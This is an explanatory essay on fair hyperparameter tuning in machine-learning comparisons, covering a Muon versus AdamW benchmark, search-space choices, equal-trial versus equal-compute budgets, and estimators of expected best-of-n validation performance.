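*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compares two optimizers, AdamW and Muon, under several budgets. AdamW, the usual choice, scales the update of each weight separately. Muon computes the update for a whole weight matrix at once and evens out its strength across directions, which takes extra matrix multiplications at every step.

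One comparison of optimizers used two small language models and one image model. The image model trained on two versions of the CIFAR-100 dataset, one balanced and one "long-tailed", in which some classes had 100 times as many examples as others. On each of these four tasks, each optimizer got 23 candidate configurations, each tested with one seed in a run a fifth of the full length. The first 12 candidates formed a grid, the next six extended its boundaries, and the last five checked extreme values. The best learning rate lay inside the search range for both optimizers on every task.

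Akhtar and colleagues selected the configuration with the lowest validation loss averaged over the run, then trained it at full length with five new seeds. For each seed, both optimizers started from the same initial weights and used the data in the same order, which removes some of the random variation from the comparison. They evaluated on the test set once, after fixing everything else.

The table shows how much lower Muon's loss was than AdamW's. Negative figures mean that AdamW did better.

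| Task | Average validation loss, equal data | Average validation loss, equal time | Final validation loss, equal time | Test loss, equal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 17.7M parameters | 3.25% | −6.96% | −3.56% | 4.77% |
| Language, 33.6M parameters | 4.46% | −3.38% | −0.73% | 7.01% |
| Images, balanced | 16.98% | 19.68% | 39.71% | 11.52% |
| Images, long-tailed | 22.44% | 22.31% | 41.09% | 26.03% |

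With equal data, Muon did better than AdamW on every task, with lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal time, AdamW did better on both language models, although the 95% interval for the 0.73% difference in final loss includes zero. Muon processed data at 34–47% of AdamW's speed because optimizer updates took 56–70% of its training time, compared with 6–9% for AdamW. Muon's gains were large enough to make up for the slower steps on images, but not on language.

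The equal-time comparison probably understates Muon's performance on language. It ends when the faster run ends, and by then Muon had completed less than half of its steps. Its learning rate, which the schedule lowers gradually over the full run, was still fairly high. A Muon run planned for the shorter time would probably have reached a lower loss. Akhtar and colleagues had also chosen both configurations for performance at equal data. In a one-seed test on the larger language model, a faster version of Muon's matrix calculation cut training time by 22% and raised the average loss by only 0.74%. On images, however, the early cut-off may have helped Muon. Its lead in final loss was much larger than at equal data, which suggests that the models were overfitting by the end of the full runs.

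The tuning budget also matters. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the expected regret, which is how much worse, on average, the best of a few randomly drawn candidates is than the best of all 23.

| Candidates tried | AdamW's regret | Muon's regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.52% | 13.66% |
| 5 | 0.42% | 1.69% |
| 10 | 0.09% | 0.67% |

These figures compare each optimizer with its own best result, so Muon's higher regret doesn't by itself make it the worse choice. With one candidate, Muon does better than AdamW if its lead under full tuning exceeds 1 − 1.0752/1.1366, or about 5.4%. With five candidates, the threshold is about 1.3%. Muon's leads on language at equal data, 3.25% and 4.46%, fall between these two values. For language, AdamW is therefore probably the better choice with one random configuration, and Muon is the better choice with five if data is the limit. This is a rough guide, because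 the regrets are averages over four tasks and come from the short runs.

The benchmark compares optimizers, and its percentages apply only to small models and an unoptimised version of Muon. The same reasoning applies to architectures because a new architecture can also change how much a model learns from each example, how long a step takes, and how hard it is to find good settings. Architectures also change the size of the finished model and the compute needed to run it, which complicates the comparison.

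### Deciding which hyperparameters to tune

In Google's terms, the architecture is the scientific hyperparameter, and each architecture gets its own search over the nuisance hyperparameters. Researchers still have to decide which settings to tune and which to fix.

Optimizer settings such as the learning rate and momentum are nuisance hyperparameters by default, because they interact most with other changes. Regularisation strength is usually one too, since the best weight decay, for example, typically depends on model size. The choice of whether to use a regularisation method at all can stay fixed. Depth and width affect how much computation a model needs, so Google usually treats them as scientific or fixed hyperparameters. In an architecture comparison, it often makes sense to tune them within a cap on parameters or computation, because the best values may differ between models.

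Two hyperparameters with the same name may not be equivalent. For example, Google notes that good learning rates for two different optimizers typically differ by several orders of magnitude. Similarly, a 24-layer Mamba has about as many parameters as a 12-layer Transformer of the same width, so searching the same range of depths for both would be unfair.

Tuning every hyperparameter would remove the caveats that come with fixing some of them, but each additional one makes the search more likely to miss good settings. With a small budget, it is better to tune the learning rate and one or two others well.

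### Choosing ranges and sampling them

The search space can matter as much as the number of trials. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) tuned AdamW over a narrow search space and a broad one that contained it. The narrow space allowed learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.005 and weight decay from 0.02 to 0.5. The broad space extended each end of both ranges by a factor of between 4 and 4,000 and also varied a momentum setting. With 20 trials, the median error for a vision Transformer on ImageNet was 22.0% with the narrow space and 23.6% with the broad one. The narrow space also did better on the other seven tasks.

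The broad space contains every good configuration in the narrow one, so a search of it would catch up with enough trials. But on the logarithmic sampling scale, the narrow ranges for learning rate and weight decay together cover only about 10% of the broad space, so only about two of 20 broad trials fall inside them. An author could therefore weaken a baseline by giving it broad ranges, even though doing so would look like extra care.

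A sensible approach is to centre each model's search ranges on its own known good values and make them equally wide on a logarithmic scale. If the new model has no known good values, a few short runs can find a range where training works. These runs count towards its tuning budget.

Random search draws each trial independently from the search ranges and usually beats grid search, which repeats values. A three-by-three grid over learning rate and one other hyperparameter tests only three learning rates in nine trials, while random search tests nine. Google recommends quasi-random search, which spreads the trials more evenly, and suggests switching to methods that use earlier results to choose new trials once the ranges are settled.

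If the best hyperparameter value lies near the edge of the search range, researchers should extend the range in that direction and run more trials. In *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers*, the hierarchical model did best at the highest learning rate in its grid. The plain Transformer's best learning rate was even higher, but the hierarchical model was never tested at that rate. Researchers should use the same rule for extending both models' ranges, or the model whose results get more scrutiny will end up with more trials.

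If a large share of trials fail because training diverges, Google advises changing the search space. Failed trials still count towards the budget, because anyone who repeats the search will have to run them too.

### Why a shared default is not neutral

A shared learning rate can distort a comparison more under one optimizer than another. Cerruti and colleagues trained models with about 350 million parameters at several learning rates, using both AdamW and Muon. With AdamW, the best rate was about 0.001 for DeltaNet and Gated DeltaNet, two linear-attention models, and about 0.0003 for softmax attention. With Muon, it was about 0.0003 for all the models. A shared rate of 0.0003 would therefore have favoured softmax attention under AdamW but given no model much advantage under Muon.

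Their longer runs may have the same problem. They list 0.0003 as the default learning rate for Gated DeltaNet with AdamW, about a third of the best rate in their short runs. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the longer runs used 14 times as many tokens and the best rate may fall as runs get longer. But when Gated DeltaNet was combined with some softmax layers, Muon reached a loss of 2.321 against AdamW's 2.356, and part of that difference may come from the learning rate. Each figure also comes from a single run.

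Softmax attention was the most sensitive to the learning rate, and the linear-attention models were less so. But in Okpekpe and Orvieto's recall experiment, Mamba was more sensitive than the Transformer, so researchers can't assume they know which architecture a coarse search will hurt.

A shared recipe can distort a whole benchmark. NAS-Bench-201 lists the accuracy of 15,625 image architectures, all trained with the same settings, and researchers use it to test methods that search for good architectures automatically. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Architecture-Aware Scaling of Hyperparameters*, retrained a random sample with initial weights and learning rates adjusted to each architecture. Their rule for the learning rate η is:

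η ∝ 1 / (q × √(ΣL³))

Here q is the width of the convolution filters, L is the number of activation layers on a path from input to output, and the sum covers all such paths. For a network with a single path, quadrupling the depth divides the learning rate by eight. With the rule, average accuracy rose by 0.44 to 2.09 points across three datasets, the gaps between architectures shrank, and the ranking changed most among the best architectures. The rule comes from an analysis of the first training step and does not cover normalisation layers, so it can only provide a starting point for a search.

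Poor tuning has also made new optimizers look better than they are. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) tested 11 optimizers and found that careful tuning removed most of the speedups earlier papers had claimed over AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters, the best alternatives were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW.

Kialy and Ben-Artzi (2026) retuned their baselines with a small search in *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. Their method adapts an image model to a new task in few epochs (passes through the training data), while the baselines' published settings suited runs of 100 epochs. For each baseline, task and run length, they adjusted the schedule and used five runs to test learning rates across a hundredfold range: the published default, and that default multiplied and divided by √10 and by 10.

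With the published settings, Kialy and Ben-Artzi's method led the best baseline by 4.0 points after 10 epochs, averaged over 19 tasks. With retuned baselines on six of these tasks, it led by 0.7 points. The task sets differ, so the two leads aren't directly comparable, but much of the early lead probably came from schedules that didn't suit short runs. Retuning the baselines didn't fully match the tuning, because Kialy and Ben-Artzi also tuned regularisation and the share of trainable weights for their own method. Even so, most groups can manage five runs per baseline, which is much better than using the default.

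### Equal trials or equal compute

When two models get the same number of trials, the one that trains more slowly gets more compute. In *Show Your Work*, Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) ran 50 random trials each for a convolutional network and for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on the same text task. A trial took 39 seconds for the network on a graphics card and 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on an ordinary processor, so the full search took over half an hour for the network and 78 seconds for logistic regression. The network's best score was higher, 40.5% against 39.8%, but logistic regression did better on average when both had fewer than 10 trials. Logistic regression could have run 250 trials in the time the network took to run 10.

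When each model gets the same number of trials, the comparison shows how easily a search finds good settings for it. Most readers with a fixed budget care more about what they get for their money, which a comparison at equal compute shows. Equal compute favours the faster model.

Giving each model the same number of trials also gives unequal coverage when one model has more hyperparameters. Suppose that good values fill a third of each hyperparameter's range, and that a trial succeeds only if every hyperparameter has a good value. With k hyperparameters, a random trial succeeds with probability p = (1/3)^k, and at least one of n trials succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 90% chance of at least one success, a model needs 6 trials with one hyperparameter, 20 with two and 62 with three. Real hyperparameters vary in importance, so the number of trials needed may grow more slowly in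 practice.

*A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) gave every architecture five trials for each asset class and forecast length, which the paper describes as choosing fairness over peak performance. Under the same assumptions, five trials succeed 87% of the time with one hyperparameter but only 17% of the time with three. The paper attributes the performance differences to model structure, but some of them may arise because some models are easier to tune in five trials.

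Researchers can reduce this problem by setting the new model's extra hyperparameters beforehand on a different dataset and searching only the ones both models share. The paper should report the runs used to set the extra hyperparameters.

### Three positions on a fair search

Dahl and colleagues argue that the search protocol, including the hyperparameter ranges, is part of the method. On this view, a comparison of Mamba with a Transformer applies only to the search procedure used for each. Their experiment with two search spaces supports this view, because AdamW's results changed with the ranges.

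They add that both searches must have the same goal. When they tuned an image network for 186,666 steps and for 233,333 steps, the median errors were 22.7% and 22.6%. A new method that matched the longer run's error in 20% fewer steps would look faster, even though the old method can do the same with a shorter schedule. Published baselines usually come from researchers who wanted the best score and had no reason to look for the shortest run.

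The weakness of this position is that authors can design a search space around the benchmark and call it part of their method. Dahl and colleagues propose limiting the tuning for each task and testing on task variations that the developers haven't seen, but few architecture papers do either.

In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020) argue that an optimizer's score should reflect the tuning it needs. They define an optimizer as an update rule plus a distribution for sampling its hyperparameters, and they measure the expected result after a given number of random trials. Across nine tasks, tuning only Adam's learning rate was the safest choice at every budget. Tuning all of Adam's hyperparameters did worse at small budgets but came within 2–3% at large ones. Variants of stochastic gradient descent were about 20% behind with few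 trials and 10% behind with many.

This describes most users' situation well, but it leaves out some of the tuning. Teja S and colleagues chose their distributions by first running a wide search on the same kinds of tasks, and they did not count this search in the score because others can reuse the result. That is reasonable for a well-known optimizer, but a new architecture has no such distributions yet. Their score also matters less to a company that will train one model at great expense and can afford a long search.

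Card and colleagues doubt that any simple rule can make a comparison fair. Giving each model the same number of trials doesn't correct for differences in their search spaces, and matching budgets by time instead favors whoever wrote faster code. They recommend reporting the hardware, run times, hyperparameter ranges, number of trials, how the search chose configurations, the best settings, and validation scores, including how the expected best score grows with the number of trials. Of 50 language-processing papers from 2018 that they checked, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges.

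Full reporting is necessary, but it can't fix a poor comparison. A reader who sees that the baseline's best learning rate was at the edge of its range knows that the search was too narrow, but not what a wider one would have found. For a paper about a new architecture, Dahl and colleagues' approach is the best starting point because it produces a precise claim that others can test. Showing results at more than one tuning budget addresses most of the concern about how much computation tuning requires.

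### Effort that no trial count records

Two people can get different results from the same number of trials. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked 31 people to tune the same image network for up to two hours. Everyone had the same data, hardware and random seed, and could change 15 hyperparameters. The rank correlation between months of experience and final accuracy was 0.60. Experienced participants also needed fewer tries to reach a given accuracy. Most of them started from the default values, while novices often guessed. Even among experts, accuracy could differ by 5%.

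This was a small study of one network and one dataset, and people with more experience may also be more skilled in other ways. It still suggests a problem with manual tuning, because researchers who propose a new model know it better than anyone else and may know the baseline only from its paper. Giving each model 20 hand-picked trials is therefore unlikely to tune both equally well. An automatic search with ranges set in advance removes much of this difference.

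Earlier tuning can also favour the baseline. The default settings for Transformers reflect years of use and thousands of unreported runs. Card and colleagues estimated this hidden effort for BiDAF, a model that answers questions about a text. Random search needed about 55 trials, or 18 days on one graphics card, before its expected score matched the published one. The original paper did not describe how the settings were chosen.

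Most of the hidden effort behind the new model comes from development. If researchers try 50 versions of a layer on a benchmark and keep the best, they have already searched on it, even if the final version gets only 10 trials. Dahl and colleagues call this implicit tuning and consider it harmless if the result carries over to new tasks. To check whether it does, researchers can keep one or two datasets untouched until the architecture is final and report results on them separately.

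AI agents make the trial count even less informative, because they can edit the training code as well as choose values, so a single "trial" can change the training recipe or even the architecture. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026), standard search algorithms beat agents based on language models when both searched a fixed space. Letting the agents edit the code narrowed the gap, and a hybrid of standard algorithm and agent did best. The agents used models from early 2026, so current ones may do better. If an agent tunes the new model, the same agent should tune the baseline with the same instructions, permissions and compute, and researchers should publish its changes to both.

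### A plan for 200 GPU-hours

Suppose a group has 200 hours on one graphics card. A full training run takes one hour for the baseline and three hours for the new model. The group wants five final runs of each model with new seeds, which take 5 × (1 + 3) = 20 hours and leave 180 hours for the search. It can give each model the same number of trials or the same number of hours, and hold back some trials to extend a hyperparameter's search range if the best value lies at the edge.

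| Runs | Baseline, equal trials | New model, equal trials | Baseline, equal compute | New model, equal compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round of search | 39 | 39 | 78 | 26 |
| Extending the ranges | 6 | 6 | 12 | 4 |
| Final seeds | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Total GPU-hours | 50 | 150 | 95 | 105 |

The equal-compute plan is usually the better choice for a paper that proposes the slower model. It also allows a comparison at equal trials, because the group can compare the first 26 of the baseline's 78 random trials with the new model's 26. The equal-trials plan allows both comparisons too, but at equal compute the new model would have only 13 first-round trials to the baseline's 39. The equal-trials plan makes more sense if the main question is how difficult the models are to tune.

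The new model's 26 trials are enough to search about two hyperparameters. If good values fill a third of each range, as assumed earlier, the chance of at least one good trial is 95% with two hyperparameters, 63% with three and 28% with four. The baseline's 78 trials are enough for three, also with a 95% chance, but the group should still tune only the learning rate and weight decay for both models and fix the rest, because the new model has too few trials for a larger search.

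Shorter search runs would allow more trials. If each search run were a fifth of the full length, as in the Muon benchmark, the same 180 hours would be enough for 450 baseline trials and 150 trials of the new model. But settings that do well early may not do well at the end of training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports that the ranking of optimizers often changed during training. A compromise is to use short runs for the first round, then train the best five or so configurations of each model at full length before choosing one.

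Before the first trial, the group should write down the search ranges, the rule for extending them, how it will treat failed runs, and the main comparison. If it waits for the results before choosing between equal trials and equal compute, it will be tempted to choose whichever makes the new model look better.

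## Reading a result when the search budgets differed

Many published comparisons give one model far more tuning trials than another. A reader can't make the budgets equal afterward, so they have to judge how much of the performance gap the extra trials could have produced.

### What extra search adds by itself

Suppose two models are identical, and the scores of their random trials follow the same normal distribution. The best of 5 trials is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above it. The model with 100 trials will therefore score about 1.35 standard deviations higher on average. If the standard deviation is 2 points, that gap is 2.7 points, which would look like a real improvement in most results tables.

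The 2.7-point lead is in validation score, and the lead in test score is usually smaller. Trial scores differ partly because some configurations are better and partly because some are lucky with their seed or with the validation examples. Only the differences in configuration quality carry over to the test set. If both parts are normal and independent, and quality accounts for a share r of the variance in validation scores, the expected test lead is r times the validation lead. With r = 0.5, the expected test lead is about 1.3 points.

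Only a small share of a validation gain from tuning may carry over to the test set. *When to Call an LLM* (2026), a study of emotion recognition in conversations, ran a 20-trial search on each of three datasets. The best validation scores were 3–4 points above the old test scores in F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, but the test scores rose by only 0.17–0.78 points. Some of the 3–4 point difference may also come from an easier validation split.

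A simple formula can also overstate how much of the best score is due to luck. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, studied a program that tries dozens of models on a dataset and keeps the best. The usual estimate of how much luck inflates the best of K scores is σ√(2 ln K), where σ is the standard error of one model's accuracy. For about 40 candidates, this formula predicted an inflation of 1.3 points, but the measured inflation reached only 0.27 points. All the candidates were scored on the same examples, so an easy set raised every score and gave the winner no special advantage.

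### When a win survives unequal tuning

*Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposes a one-sided rule. If the model with the smaller budget wins, the result stands, because tuning that model more would not have reversed the outcome. If the model with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the model, the budget or both. The paper's example is an LSTM that Melis and colleagues tuned with 1,500 rounds of Bayesian optimisation, a search that uses earlier results to choose the next trial. A new model tuned with fewer trials has to beat this LSTM for the comparison to be conclusive, because if it loses, it may only have needed more tuning.

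The rule assumes that more search never hurts. This is true by definition for validation scores, since the best score so far can't fall, and nearly true for test scores. Chistyakov, Sergazinov and Babenko (2026), in *Beyond Foundation Models*, ran random searches of different sizes on 51 tabular datasets and measured how often each beat a search of 200 configurations on the test set. The win rate peaked at 50–53% with 500 to 750 configurations and fell to 49–51% with 4,000, because the largest searches overfitted the validation data. The loss is too small to undermine the rule. The experiment also suggests that the size of a mismatch matters less once both searches are large. Searching 4,000 configurations gained nothing over searching 200, but when the reference search had only 25 or 64, larger searches won up to 60% of the time. Networks with more hyperparameters may keep improving for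 longer as the search grows.

A bigger problem is that the number of trials may not show which model was tuned more. In Dahl and colleagues' experiment, AdamW did better with 20 trials in a narrow search space than with 20 in a broad space that contained it. A new model with 10 trials in ranges that its developers narrowed over months may therefore be better tuned than a baseline with 50 trials in broad ranges. In that case, it would be wrong to use the rule to defend the new model's win. The rule works only if the search spaces are similarly broad and the trial counts include the runs used to choose the ranges.

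The rule also requires that both models' configurations were chosen on validation data and that both searches kept to their stated budgets. Zhang and Zhao describe how their own program, Orcetra, seemed to win when neither condition was met. With a nominal 60 seconds per dataset, Orcetra had the best score on 57.1% of 513 datasets, compared with 21.6% for AutoGluon and 10.9% for FLAML, two established AutoML programs. But Orcetra picked its model by test score. It also finished whatever it was training when time ran out, so its median run took 120 seconds, compared with 62 for AutoGluon and 70 for FLAML.

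Zhang and Zhao corrected both faults and reran 143 of the datasets. Orcetra's share of wins on these fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, and its leads over the other two programs were no longer statistically significant. On 104 datasets where they could isolate the effect, choosing by test score had added 4.8 percentage points to its share of wins. They attribute most of the remaining drop to the extra computing time. The stated budgets had made the original comparison look matched.

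Finally, the gap between the models has to be larger than the noise. If trial scores are normally distributed, the best of 5 varies from one search to the next with a standard deviation 0.67 times that of a single trial, or about 1.3 points when the single-trial standard deviation is 2 points. A lightly tuned model that wins by half a point may just have drawn a lucky configuration, even though extra tuning can't explain its win.

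### The expected best-of-n score

When the more heavily tuned model wins, the scores from its search can show how it would have done with fewer trials. Dodge and colleagues measure this with expected validation performance, the average validation score of the best configuration found in n random trials.

Let F(v) be the probability that one random trial scores v or less. The best of n trials scores v or less only if all n of them do. The trials are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

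P(best of n ≤ v) = F(v)ⁿ

The true F is unknown, but a search that has already run B trials provides an estimate. Sort the scores from lowest to highest as v₁, v₂, …, v_B. A share i/B of the trials scored vᵢ or less, so i/B is the estimate of F(vᵢ). The probability that vᵢ is the best of n is then the probability that the best is at most vᵢ minus the probability that it is at most vᵢ₋₁. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding up gives the expected best:

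Eₙ = Σ vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i−1)/B)ⁿ]

Dodge and colleagues illustrate their method with validation accuracies from their comparison of logistic regression and a convolutional network, which classified the sentiment of film reviews. Five of the scores for logistic regression were 39.8, 32.0, 38.8, 31.1 and 39.5, and five of the network's were 38.9, 26.1, 26.4, 40.5 and 36.1. With n = 1, each score has a weight of one fifth, so the expected score is the mean: 36.2 for logistic regression and 33.6 for the network. With n = 2, the weights from lowest to highest score are 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.28 and 0.36. For logistic regression, this gives

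0.04 × 31.1 + 0.12 × 32.0 + 0.20 × 38.8 + 0.28 × 39.5 + 0.36 × 39.8 = 38.2

The network gets 36.9. With n = 5, it moves ahead, 39.7 to 39.6. The best scores alone, 40.5 and 39.8, don't show that logistic regression is the better choice for a small budget.

The crossing comes too early in this example because the five scores are not a random sample and include the best score from each model's full search. In the full searches, the curves cross at about 10 trials. The network needed about 16 trials to reach an expected score of 39.5.

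The same scores show that the normal distribution is only a rough guide. The five logistic regression scores have a mean of 36.2 and a standard deviation of 4.3, so the normal formula predicts a best score of about 45.9 from 50 trials. The actual best was 39.8. Trial scores often have a long tail of failures and a ceiling that no configuration exceeds. When they do, the spread comes mostly from bad configurations, and further search improves the best score much less than the normal formula predicts.

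Calculating the curve requires no extra training, only the scores from a completed search. It can't extend beyond B trials, and it never rises above the best observed score. Multiplying n by the average time per trial gives a curve over computing time, which allows a fairer comparison when one model trains more slowly.

### What the curves showed about published comparisons

Dodge and colleagues used time-based curves to re-examine advice about ELMo, a pretrained network that supplies representations of words. An earlier paper had concluded, without specifying a budget, that it was better to keep ELMo's weights fixed than to continue training them on the new task. With 50 trials per method on a sentiment task, this held for budgets between about 6 hours and 1 day. With 10 days, continued training did better. With less than 2 hours, it was best to use GloVe, a simpler set of word vectors,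 instead of ELMo.

They also estimated how many search trials it would take to reach published scores. The paper that introduced SciTail, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, reported that its new model, DGEM, beat three baselines. Under random search, the simplest baseline, which counts overlapping words, reached its published score in expectation after 2 trials, while DGEM took 20. More trials raised every model well above its published score, and the best model changed with the budget, although the three neural models scored close to one another.

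This suggests that the SciTail baselines had too little tuning, but it doesn't prove that DGEM had ten times as much. A model that is harder to tune needs more random trials to reach the same level of tuning. The original paper did not describe its search, so Dodge and colleagues had to choose the search spaces themselves, and different ranges would give different trial counts.

BiDAF needed about 55 random trials to match its published score. Its developers may have run a long search or used experience to find good settings quickly. Either way, a group that gives BiDAF five random trials on a new dataset will probably get a poorly tuned model.

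Readers can rarely draw these curves from a published paper. In Dodge and colleagues' survey of 50 papers, only 10% gave any information on the distribution of scores, and only 10% gave the number of trials. Only 24% gave the validation score, although 92% described their data splits. None reported everything on the proposed checklist.

### The dispute over how to estimate the curve

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the formula for Eₙ gives too low a value on average when n is greater than 1. The formula treats the B recorded scores as the whole population and draws n of them with replacement, so it can draw the same trial twice. A repeated trial adds nothing to the search, which lowers the expected best score.

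Their alternative averages the best score over every possible set of n different trials. The score ranked i from the bottom is the best of a set if the other n − 1 members come from the i − 1 scores below it. Its weight is therefore

C(i−1, n−1) / C(B, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated searches equals the true value. For the ten scores above, the two formulas give:

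| Trials (n) | Logistic regression, original formula | Network, original formula | Logistic regression, unbiased formula | Network, unbiased formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.24 | 33.60 | 36.24 | 33.60 |
| 2 | 38.23 | 36.90 | 38.73 | 37.73 |
| 3 | 39.05 | 38.45 | 39.61 | 39.58 |
| 4 | 39.41 | 39.23 | 39.74 | 40.18 |
| 5 | 39.58 | 39.66 | 39.80 | 40.50 |

The network moves ahead at n = 4 with the unbiased formula and only at n = 5 with the original one. The original formula can draw the same poor trial twice, which lowers the network's estimate more than the baseline's because the network's scores are more spread out.

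Tang and colleagues found a case in which the bias reverses the conclusion. They compared an LSTM with a simpler network on a document classification task, using simulated searches based on real scores. The LSTM was truly better at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, but with 25 recorded trials, the original formula put the simpler network ahead on average. They also tested the bootstrap, a common method that resamples the recorded scores to get confidence intervals. By n = 20, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time. Resampling cannot produce a score higher than the best one recorded, so the intervals don't account for the possibility of a better result.

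Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, who proposed the original formula, replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) that an unbiased estimate can still typically be further from the truth. In simulated searches of 30 trials, the unbiased formula's estimates varied more from search to search, and the original formula had the smaller average squared error, which counts both bias and variation. They also ran 100 real trials each for a convolutional network and a linear model, then repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 trials. The network had the higher expected score at every budget in the full data, but in the samples the unbiased formula gave the linear model the higher expected score more often than the original formula did.

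This second experiment compares the models at n = B, where the unbiased formula returns the highest score in the sample, while the original formula also gives weight to lower scores. That weighting helped identify the better model because the network was also ahead at every smaller budget. In Tang and colleagues' example, the better model was behind at small budgets, so the same weighting led to the wrong choice. The original formula is therefore safer when one model leads throughout, and the unbiased one when the curves cross near the end of the search. Researchers can mostly avoid the choice by running many more trials than the budget they want to compare. With 100 recorded trials, Dodge and colleagues' curves looked roughly the same under either formula.

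### Adding uncertainty to the curve

The choice of formula often matters less than which trials the search happened to draw. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, took two samples of 25 trials from the data behind Tang and colleagues' example. In one sample, the LSTM overtook the simpler network after 20 trials by the original formula and after 13 by the unbiased one. In the other, it never did by either formula, and a reader could not have told from the curves alone that 25 trials were too few.

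Lourie and colleagues developed confidence bands that do give this warning. The position of each ranked score in the true distribution follows a known probability law, whatever the shape of that distribution. This gives upper and lower limits for F at every score, and raising them to the power n gives limits for the best of n trials. The bands cover the median search instead of the average because one very unlikely but extreme score can shift an average a long way.

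As a rule of thumb, they suggest treating the evidence that one model beats another as weak if one model's band excludes the other's estimated curve, fair if both bands do this, and strong if the bands don't overlap. The condition should hold over a substantial part of the curve. With 48 trials each and 80% bands, they found strong evidence that the language model DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor, DeBERTa, at every budget.

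The bands need many recorded trials. For DeBERTaV3, an 80% band needed about 6.25 × k of them to have a useful upper limit for the first k trials. At that ratio, a search of 48 trials gives useful limits only up to a budget of 7 or 8. A budget of 20 would need about 125 trials, and few architecture papers run that many for a baseline.

A later method gets more from a small search by assuming a shape for the distribution of the best scores. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, argue that the loss rises approximately quadratically near the best configuration. The share of random configurations whose loss is within g of the best possible is then proportional to g^(γ/2), where γ is the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter. Ignoring seed noise, the gap between the best loss found in n trials and the best possible loss shrinks in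 proportion to n^(−2/γ). Going from 5 trials to 100 divides this gap by 20 if two hyperparameters matter, but only by about 4.5 if four do. The effect of a mismatch in trials therefore depends on the model, since one with two important hyperparameters may be almost fully tuned when one with four still has much to gain.

Lourie and colleagues checked this with 1,024 random trials on each of a small language model, a fine-tuned DeBERTaV3 and an image network. The predicted shape fitted the best 34–57% of configurations, and the fitted curve stayed within the 95% confidence bands. With 48 trials, their new bands extended beyond the end of the search, whereas the older ones became useless after 8 trials. The researcher has to judge by eye where the bowl shape begins, so extrapolations from a small search call for some caution.

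Other recent papers use such curves mainly to study tuning itself. *Training neural networks faster with minimal tuning using pre-computed lists of hyperparameters* (2025) compared a fixed list of five configurations with random search, using 70% bands for the random search. The list clearly saved trials on an image task, but not on predicting ad clicks or on translation. The benchmark of Muon and AdamW also reported how much worse each optimizer performs with fewer candidates. Such curves would be just as useful in papers that propose architectures, where unequal tuning is a common objection.

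### When a paper gives only the best score

The mean and spread of the trials can't be recovered from a single best score, so no formula can turn that score into a curve. The conclusions it supports depend first on which data produced it. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) showed that the highest of several noisy estimates overestimates the best true performance on average, and that no estimator is unbiased for most common distributions. In one example from earlier work, a classifier that could do no better than guessing had a true error of 50%, but its lowest measured error across settings was 41.7%. If a paper used the same data to choose its configuration and report its score, beating the baseline doesn't show that any single configuration is really better.

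If the configuration was chosen on validation data and scored on separate test data, the bias is downward. The search sometimes misses the best configuration, so the test score is on average a little below what that configuration could achieve. A lead measured this way is more trustworthy, although the search budgets may still differ.

Researchers who propose a new model can usually correct for a mismatch in search budgets, because they have the model's trial scores. Suppose they ran 100 random trials and the baseline paper ran 5. They can calculate the new model's expected best score from 5 trials and compare that with the baseline. With 100 recorded trials, sampling with or without replacement gives nearly the same estimate. If the new model's best score is 75.0, its expected best of 5 is 73.0 and the baseline's score is 72.5, the lead shrinks from 2.5 points to 0.5. The baseline's score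 comes from a single search, and if its trials vary by 2 points, another search of 5 could easily have scored a point higher or lower. In that case, the 0.5-point lead is no good evidence of an advantage at 5 trials.

This calculation uses validation scores, but most baseline papers give only test scores. The authors can rank the new model's trials by validation score, keep the same weights, and replace each validation score in the sum with that trial's test score. The result is the expected test score of a configuration chosen from n trials. They have to score all 100 models on the test set, but they must not use those scores to choose anything.

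A reviewer can ask for the list of trial scores, which takes almost no effort to provide. A reader without the list can run a small random search of the baseline, say 20 trials, plot the expected best score against the number of trials, and see where the published baseline score falls on that curve. If the expected best of 3 trials already matches the published score, the baseline was either lightly tuned or easy to tune, and a few more trials will show how much further tuning improves it. If the curve is still below the published score after 20 trials, poor tuning is less likely to explain why the baseline did worse than the new architecture.

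### Why the formulas fail for adaptive and manual searches

Both formulas assume that every trial is an independent draw from the same distribution. Bayesian optimisation and a person who adjusts the learning rate after each run both break this assumption, because they move towards settings that worked before. Later trials are then better than earlier ones, but the formulas assume that the trials could have come in any order.

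Suppose a researcher tunes a model by hand and gets scores of 30, 34, 37, 39 and 40, in that order. The original formula gives an expected score of 36 after one trial and 38 after two, but the researcher actually had 30 and 34. The curve makes the model look much easier to tune than it was, and a comparison with a randomly searched baseline would favour the adaptively tuned model at every small budget.

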